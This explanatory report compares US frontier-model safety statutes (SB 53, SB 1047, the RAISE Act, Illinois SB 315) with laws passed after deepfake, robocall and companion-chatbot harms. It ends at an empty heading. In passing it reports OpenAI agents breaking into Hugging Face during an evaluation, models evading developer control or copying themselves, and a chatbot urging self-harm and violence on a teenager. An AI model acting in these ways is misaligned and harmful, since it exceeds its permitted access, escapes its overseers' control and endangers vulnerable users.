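# Frontier-model safety laws and harm-driven AI laws in the United States

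## What frontier-model safety laws regulate, and how they differ from harm-driven laws

Frontier-model safety laws are state statutes that place duties on the companies training the largest artificial intelligence models. They are meant to prevent disasters on the scale of a mass-casualty attack or a billion dollars of damage. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. California's governor had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a Utah bill, HB 286, failed in 2026.

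When legislators wrote these bills, no AI model had caused a disaster of that kind. Most other American AI laws of the period responded to harms that had already happened, such as someone faking a politician's voice or a sexual image of a classmate. Those laws mostly bind the person who misuses an AI system or the business that offers it to the public. Since July 2026, there has been some evidence on whether rules written before an incident fit the incident when it comes.

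### Training a model and deploying it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. The developer runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Further rounds of training follow, such as fine-tuning (more training on a narrower set of data) and reinforcement learning (adjusting the weights according to scores on the model's answers). The developer then makes the model available, and other businesses build it into tools that screen job applicants or answer customers.

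Statutes define "deploy" differently. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company deploys a model by making it available to a third party, so the deployer is ordinarily the company that trained the model. Colorado's AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines "deploy" as using a high-risk AI system. In this second sense, which is the usual one in AI policy, a deployer is a business or person that uses a system, as distinct from the developer that trained the model.

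A legislature can place duties on the developer of a model or on the deployer. The deployer knows what the system is used for and whom it could harm. A bank, for example, can tell a rejected borrower the reason, whereas the developer of the underlying model has never heard of the borrower. But some dangers arise before there is any deployer. A thief may copy the weights of an unreleased model, or the developer may use it internally for work that nobody outside the company can see. California's SB 53 also covers this stage by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

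Frontier-model safety laws limit most of a developer's duties to catastrophic risk. This addresses the objection that developers shouldn't be bound because they can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose model. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool falls outside this definition, even if it rejects a large number of applicants.

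### The threshold of 10^26 operations

All three state laws identify a frontier model by how much computation was used to train it. The threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Under SB 53, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The model must also be a foundation model, meaning it is trained on broad data, produces general output and can perform a wide range of tasks, so a model built only to forecast the weather would not qualify at any size.

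The figure is a total number of operations, not operations per second, although the usual abbreviation, FLOP, makes the two easy to confuse. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the figure if it ran at that speed throughout. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

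The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, the order gave a long definition of these models based on dangerous capabilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons. The order also told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duty. Until the department did so, the placeholder was more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) also uses 10^26 as a provisional figure in its rules on foreign customers of American cloud services.

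The threshold began as a stopgap. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), but California legislators had already put the threshold into SB 1047. California, New York and Illinois later enacted the threshold into law, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 that the U.S. House of Representatives has yet to pass, uses the same definition.

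The bills differ in the conditions they add to the computing threshold. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final version narrowed coverage by replacing that clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 has neither condition, but it imposes heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that crossed the computing threshold with little revenue would still have to report critical safety incidents (the events that a frontier law obliges developers to disclose to the state), but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

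Computing power is useful as a legal test because outsiders can verify it, capability tends to rise with it, and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. But it is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and the Institute for Law & AI's paper warns that better algorithms may yield very capable models below the threshold. A threshold can also cover models that pose little risk. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by Maldonado, describes the difficulty of writing a definition that covers dangerous models without burdening fairly benign ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, concludes that regulators with a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

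California's provision for revising the definitions is weak because the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The department must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

As of 2026, no government publishes a list of the developers above the computing threshold, and companies seldom disclose how much computing they used to train a model. Mondaq puts the number of models above the threshold at "only a handful", and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The best guess at the developers is the five that Epoch AI, a research group, named in September 2026 as among the world's top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). That ranking has no legal force. The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2026 was for xAI's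 Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer training at 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model to pose systemic risk, would cross the American threshold in about a year and a half.

### The company frameworks behind the statutes

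Several developers had written safety rules for themselves before any state required them. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House they would test their systems before release and share information about risks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. In these documents, a company lists the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets levels at which it would treat them as serious, and describes the safeguards it will apply at each level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge to publish such frameworks and follow them.

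The later statutes closely resemble these documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the Seoul commitments (which had 20 signatories by its count), the EU's code of practice and a legislative proposal by Anthropic. All nine have the developer write a safety framework, assess and mitigate risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. CSIS also finds that the modest bills, which mirrored industry practice, became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

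In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The statute requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state can seek civil penalties if they do not. But developers still choose their own thresholds for dangerous capability. The law may therefore change little for a company that already kept to a serious framework. It has more effect on a company that had none or was tempted to drop one.

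### Anticipatory and harm-driven laws

Legislators pass an anticipatory law to prevent a kind of harm that has not yet occurred. They introduce or pass a harm-driven law in response to a particular harm that has occurred. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the agenda of the public and lawmakers at the same time. Harm-driven laws often follow a focusing event, though a slow build-up of complaints can also lead to them.

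To classify a bill, one needs to know what its sponsors cited, what had happened before they introduced it, and whom its duties bind. Sponsors' statements are useful but imperfect evidence, since a politician may cite a recent scandal to promote a bill drafted for other reasons. Dates help check these statements, because an event that came after a bill's introduction cannot explain why anyone wrote it, although it may help explain why it passed. The test also considers whom the duties bind because frontier laws differ from most AI laws in this respect as well as in timing.

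SB 53 is easy to classify as a frontier-model safety law. Its duties fall on developers. Its findings express "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The findings cite an expert report for the governor and testimony at hearings, but no incident. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

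Some AI laws are harder to classify. The National Law Review advises businesses to follow two tracks of state legislation, frontier AI governance and algorithmic fairness. The second began with Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes a duty of reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The duty applied to both developers and deployers when a system was a substantial factor in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers had to give deployers the information needed to complete a required impact assessment. Deployers also had to tell consumers about the system's role in a decision and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible.

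Colorado's act was anticipatory in that its summary mentions no victim or scandal and its duties were meant to work before anyone was harmed. The label fits only loosely, though, because biased software was already a known problem in 2024. New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring tools in 2021. Unlike the frontier bills, which were meant to prevent a first occurrence, Colorado's act was meant to prevent more of a known harm.

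The act's duties never came into force. Legislators postponed them from February to June 2026, and on May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the impact assessments, the risk programs and the duty of reasonable care, and relies on notices and disclosures (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The original act may have been replaced partly because it covered ordinary employers, lenders and landlords, and so had many more potential opponents than a law that covers five or so AI companies.

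California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) also breaks the pattern, because it binds developers but does not address catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin (2025) explains that developers of generative AI must disclose information about the datasets they trained on, apparently including copyrighted works. Authors were already suing AI companies over the use of their books when the legislature took up the bill, so its timing is closer to that of a harm-driven law. It also covers much smaller companies than SB 53 does. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) points out that a company counts as a developer even if it only fine-tunes someone else's model for public use, and the definition sets no minimum for computing power or revenue. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* adds that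 the change must materially alter the system's functionality or performance.

A law's target and its timing can therefore vary independently. The frontier laws are unusual because they impose duties on a handful of developers to address a harm that nobody had yet experienced. The table lists them in chronological order with the other laws and surrounding events.

| Date | Bill or event |
|---|---|
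| October 2023 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14110, with the 10^26 threshold |
| January 2024 | Robocalls in New Hampshire imitate Biden's voice before the primary |
| February 2024 | State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| May 2024 | Developers sign the Seoul commitments; Colorado enacts its AI Act |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom signs AB 2013 and vetoes SB 1047 |
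| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53; President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 |
| May 2025 | Trump signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate deepfakes |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 on companion chatbots |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
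| Early 2026 | Utah's HB 286 fails |
| March 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI Act |
| July 6, 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois' SB 315 |
| July 11–13, 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation |
| July 23, 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
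| January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |
| January 2028 | The main duties of Illinois' SB 315 begin |

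## Laws that followed a harm: intimate deepfakes, election robocalls and companion chatbots

The federal law on intimate deepfakes, the federal ruling on AI robocalls and California's law on companion chatbots each followed a harm with a known date. We can therefore measure how long officials took to respond and check whether anyone had drafted a rule before the harm happened. The three cases also show whom officials chose to regulate.

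### Intimate deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023, two American high school students became victims of sexual deepfakes. Classmates had run public photos from the students' social media profiles through "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary picture into a fake nude. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, traces the federal law to their cases. The students' families called for federal action at a hearing in June 2024, and Senator Ted Cruz sponsored a bill that quickly gained co-sponsors from both parties.

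Celebrities were also targets. In February 2024 Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, listed "a vile video featuring Taylor Swift" among recent AI fakes. Her remark appears in a statement attached to the FCC's robocall ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024).

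The Senate passed Cruz's bill on February 13, 2025, the House passed it on April 28, and President Trump signed it on May 19. The statute, the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), has one part for individuals and another for platforms.

The part for individuals makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images that were made or altered with AI or other technology and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. They must also show that what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern and that the person had not voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. When the victim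 is under 18, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

Making a fake is not an offense under the act. A student who created a nude image of a classmate and kept it to himself would not break this law unless he threatened to publish it. Sharing the image might not always be an offense either. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that Congress did not define "publish", and that a court might not apply the word to an image sent to one other person.

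The platform rules apply to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host material from users, and to sites that make a business of nonconsensual intimate images. Each platform had a year to set up a process for victims to request removal. After a valid request, the platform must take the image down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these duties in the same way as its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The duties took effect on May 19, 2026, as the National Law Review (2026) reported.

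Miers accepts that the harm is serious but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". The statute's incentives partly support this objection. A platform risks FTC enforcement if it leaves an image up for more than 48 hours, but it is not liable if it removes a lawful image in good faith. A removal request must include a signature, contact details, the location of the image and a brief statement of good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual. A cautious company with thousands of requests would probably remove most of the images without much investigation.

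The act also has a drafting problem, according to the Congressional Research Service. The criminal provisions treat "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal provisions mention only the first. A court could therefore conclude that platforms don't have to remove deepfakes. The reading that they do have to looks stronger, because the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

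Most of the act's legal ideas are older than the 2023 deepfakes. According to the Congressional Research Service, states had been passing laws against the nonconsensual distribution of intimate images for 12 years, and New York's law expressly covers digitally created or altered images. In 2022 Congress gave victims a federal right to sue but did not make clear whether it covered altered images. The students' experience exposed a gap in these laws and gave families a reason to go to Congress. The act also covers ordinary "revenge porn."

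### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to potential voters in the state. The calls played a recording that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote on Tuesday and to "save your vote" for November.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. He wrote a script and sent it to an acquaintance, who made the recording the same day using software from ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice generation. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. Kramer then had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was working on a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. The former chair complained to the state attorney general's office the next morning.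 Kramer later said he was trying to highlight a need for AI rules.

The FCC adopted its ruling on February 2 and released it on February 8, 18 days after the calls. The ruling interprets the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which bars callers from using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior consent of the person called, except in emergencies and some other cases. The commission decided that a cloned voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking the words. Anyone who places such a call must therefore have consent and identify who is responsible for it. Telemarketers must also offer a way to opt out. Rosenworcel said that state attorneys general could now pursue callers for damages.

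The FCC had stated the same view before the calls, which makes the speed of this response less impressive. In a notice published on November 16, 2023, it asked for comments on AI and robocalls and said that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 act. On January 16, five days before Kramer's calls, 26 state attorneys general urged the commission to confirm this, and no commenter opposed it. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought that Rosenworcel's proposal was a response to both the calls and the attorneys general (*FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*, 2024).

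The ruling itself mentions the New Hampshire calls only in a footnote, but Commissioner Geoffrey Starks made them his first example of harm from voice cloning in a separate statement. He and Rosenworcel also mentioned scams in which criminals imitate a grandchild who needs money, and Starks cited press reports from 2023 of parents who heard a fake recording of their child being kidnapped. The evidence suggests that the election calls sped up a ruling the commission was already likely to make.

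The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not under the ruling. The act prohibits displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls onto the phone network, had already agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse either of them of violating the 1991 act. Kramer could have faced the same fine for using a human impressionist. However, the FCC said in its order that a cloned voice combined with a false number may be further evidence of bad intent.

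The penalties have not worked well against Kramer. A jury acquitted him of all state charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Five months later, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters in a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters. He has refused to pay either that sum or the FCC's fine, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

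The government may have to take him to court to collect the fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue fines, but on the understanding that they bind no one until the Justice Department sues. Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* (2026) quotes lawyers who advise companies not to treat such a fine as definitely owed. Even when an agency rules quickly, then, enforcement can be slow and uncertain.

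### Teenagers harmed by chatbots and California's SB 243

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself on February 28, 2024. For months he had been chatting with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, and he had told it about his suicidal thoughts. His mother filed a wrongful death lawsuit in October 2024. That December, a Texas family sued over J.F., a 17-year-old with autism who had begun to cut himself. According to press accounts, one chatbot had raised the idea of self-harm with him, and another had suggested that murdering his parents could be an acceptable response to their rules.

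State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. In April, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described both lawsuits in a background document for legislators, *Companion chatbots* (2025). Padilla says in it that the Florida teenager's death made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". The death and both lawsuits came before the bill, which is consistent with his explanation.

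The bill also had a different origin from SB 53, which three advocacy groups had sponsored. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) lists the bill's author as the source of SB 243. Supporters included Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics, California. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 5 on June 3, and the Assembly passed it 59 to 1 on September 10. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025.

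The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) places the duties on an "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The definition excludes customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants.

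An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line when they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is artificial. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the minor or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

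Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state seeks the penalties. SB 243 addresses a harm with identifiable victims, so lawmakers could rely on them and their families to enforce it.

The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. The April version prohibited operators from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can make a product addictive. It also required regular third-party audits and the three-hour reminders for every user. By September, legislators had removed the ban and the audit requirement, and had limited the reminders to users known to be minors.

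They also changed what operators must report to the state. The April version required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot brought up the subject. Starting in July 2027, the enacted law requires them to report how many times they referred users to crisis services and to describe their protocols. In a California Senate press release, Padilla's office presented the reports as a way to learn more about how chatbots affect mental health. But a count of referrals will not show how often a chatbot raised suicide or self-harm on its own, which is close to what happened in the J.F. case.

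Opponents raised two main objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that the rules on rewards and suicide protocols regulated speech based on its content and would fail under the First Amendment. It also considered the protocol requirement too vague for companies to know whether they had complied. An industry coalition including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the definitions imposed unnecessary burdens on general-purpose AI models. This complaint was partly about reminders for users who already know they are talking to a machine, and the amendments addressed some of it.

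The Judiciary Committee's list of related legislation includes no earlier companion chatbot bill. It does include a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds and a 2022 law on the design of online services for children, so some of Padilla's ideas had precedents. Still, SB 243 is the clearest case of the three of a harm creating a law, because the FCC already had a position on cloned voices and Congress could draw on older laws about intimate images.

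### The time from harm to rule

| Harm | Rule | Time between them | What existed before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of two high school students, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed May 19, 2025 | About 19 months | State laws on intimate images; a federal right to sue from 2022 |
| New Hampshire robocalls, January 21, 2024 | FCC ruling, released February 8, 2024 | 18 days | An FCC notice of November 2023 that took the same position |
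| Death of Sewell Setzer III, February 28, 2024 | SB 243, signed October 13, 2025 | About 19 and a half months | Laws on addictive feeds and children's online services |

The two statutes took almost the same time. The FCC was much faster because it was interpreting an old act, had already asked for comments and needed only the votes of its own commissioners. Its time also depends on the starting date. Starks cited a March 2023 press report about scammers imitating people's relatives, and from that date the ruling took about 11 months.

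How quickly SB 243 followed the harm also depends on the starting date. Most legislators could not have known about Setzer's death until his mother sued in October 2024. Padilla introduced the bill about three months after the lawsuit, and Newsom signed it about a year after. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law 11 months after the families' hearing, but victims had to wait another year for the removal duties to take effect. Counting from October 2023, they waited about 31 months for a federal deadline requiring platforms to act.

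A visible harm does not necessarily make a bill pass faster. SB 243 took eight and a half months from introduction to signature, and SB 53, which did not follow a comparable incident, took almost nine months in the same California session. The legislative calendar probably explains much of the similarity. Setzer's death seems to have influenced whether anyone wrote a chatbot bill, and perhaps how many legislators voted for it, more than how quickly it passed.

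### Whether the rules reach the training of a model

None of the three rules imposes a duty on model training. The TAKE IT DOWN Act binds people who publish nonconsensual intimate images and the platforms that host them. A company has no duty under the act merely for training or selling a nudify tool. If the company's site also makes such images available as a regular part of its business, the site may count as a platform, but the duty would still be to remove images on request. The FCC's ruling binds callers. In its order against Kramer, the FCC identified ElevenLabs as the maker of the software but did not penalize the company.

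SB 243 comes closest to regulating how a model is trained. An operator that trained its chatbot's model might retrain it to prevent dangerous answers, but the law leaves the method open, so the operator could filter the model's output instead. If one company trains a model and another uses it to run a companion app, the duties fall on the company running the app. The law has no threshold for computing power, and a small operator using a small model has the same duties as a large one.

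Some other laws and bills with a similar history are exceptions. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data, but doesn't restrict what they train on. Utah's failed HB 286 combined child-protection provisions with duties on frontier developers.

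## California's SB 1047, passed and vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 would have placed duties on AI developers before they began training a model, a stage that the rules on deepfakes, robocalls and companion chatbots do not cover. It was the first frontier-model bill to reach a governor. The California legislature passed it in August 2024 despite opposition from most of the technology industry, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

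### The author, the sponsors and their evidence

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, first outlined the idea in September 2023 in SB 294, an intent bill that described what the legislature might enact later and imposed no duties. He introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024.

In the California legislature, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps write it and then lobbies for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco charity concerned with catastrophic risk. Encode Justice was a youth-led group that campaigned on AI policy. Economic Security California Action works on issues such as guaranteed income and corporate concentration.

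The sponsors' letters in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) give different reasons for supporting the bill. The Center for AI Safety wrote about extinction and autonomous AI agents. Economic Security California Action objected that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models, and it wanted a ban on price discrimination. Early versions of the bill included such a ban, along with a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

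Neither the Senate committee nor the Assembly's privacy committee recorded which sponsor drafted which provision, or who paid for the sponsors' work. Critics of the bill often pointed out that one sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, had received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grants show that donors worried about AI risk helped build the center, but not that anyone commissioned the bill. The opponents had financial backing too. Chamber of Progress, one of the most outspoken, is a trade group funded by technology companies.

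Neither committee's analysis names an incident in which a frontier model had caused serious harm. Staff relied instead on warnings, quoting the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause on training the largest systems. They also quoted a one-sentence statement from that year, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety had organized the statement, so it was not independent of the bill's sponsors, but its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, companies the bill would have regulated.

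The most specific evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that had tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR thought it was no longer obvious that systems more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm. Wiener similarly told the Senate committee that current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's subject as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

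### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to Newsom applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a training run would have reached both limits at once. At half that price, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost $50 million, and a developer could have doubled its size before the law applied. Further price drops would have exempted still larger models.

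From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold by regulation, but not the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation. The Assembly committee recognized that the legislature might someday have to lower that figure.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm" from a covered model. This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

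The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier version had a broader exception, for any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee's staff noted that this exception might cover a robot that stabbed many people, because the robot's creator could have stabbed them without it.

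Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The developer would also have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The public would have seen a redacted version, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one.

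The bill's central restriction would have barred developers from releasing a covered model after training if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same restriction would have applied to using the model inside the company for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. Before releasing the model or using it in this way, the developer would have had to assess it and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

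The bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, and a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. An incident was reportable only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request. This wording might have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

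For a first violation, the bill would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They would have been small compared with a harm of $500 million, but the attorney general could also have sought damages and punitive damages. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

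Besides regulating developers, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. It would also have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state, even when the model was too small for the bill to cover.

### How legislators weakened the bill, and what Anthropic asked for

Under the version that the Senate committee heard in April 2024, a developer had to determine before training whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in the model. If it could, it was exempt from most of the other duties. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, arguing that nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Senate committee's staff replied that the developer could train the model either way, provided it adopted safeguards.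 They also conceded that most developers would probably be unable to rule out hazardous capabilities in advance. In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption, so that developers of all covered models had the same duties.

The largest concessions came in August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with significant changes (Waters, 2024, *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists new versions dated August 19 and 22. The table compares the Assembly committee's June version with the final text.

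| Subject | June 2024 version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board and the Government Operations Agency |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |
| Audits | From 2028, with a certificate required before release | From 2026, every year, with no certificate required for release |
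| Basis for the 10 and 30 percent penalties | Development cost, excluding labor | Cost of the computing used for training |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Prices for models and cloud computing | Public price lists and no unlawful discrimination | No rule |

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases. California law already made people liable for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care, so the change brought the bill closer to a duty that developers arguably already had. The final text required audits two years earlier, a change that did not favor the industry. Dropping the pricing rules removed much of what Economic Security California Action had wanted.

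Many of the August changes followed a July 23 letter from Anthropic, which offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to judge developers mainly by results. Each company would write its own safety plan, and a court would consider the plan's quality if a catastrophe happened. The state would have little power to punish inadequate precautions beforehand. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division, the pricing rules and the checks on cloud customers, and to narrow the whistleblower section.

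Anthropic got much of what it wanted. Amendments removed the division and the pricing rules, and made the quality of a developer's protocol one of four factors for judging reasonable care. The bill kept the checks on cloud customers, broad whistleblower protection, and the power to seek an injunction before any harm occurred. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI came out against the bill the same week.

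### Was the bill premature?

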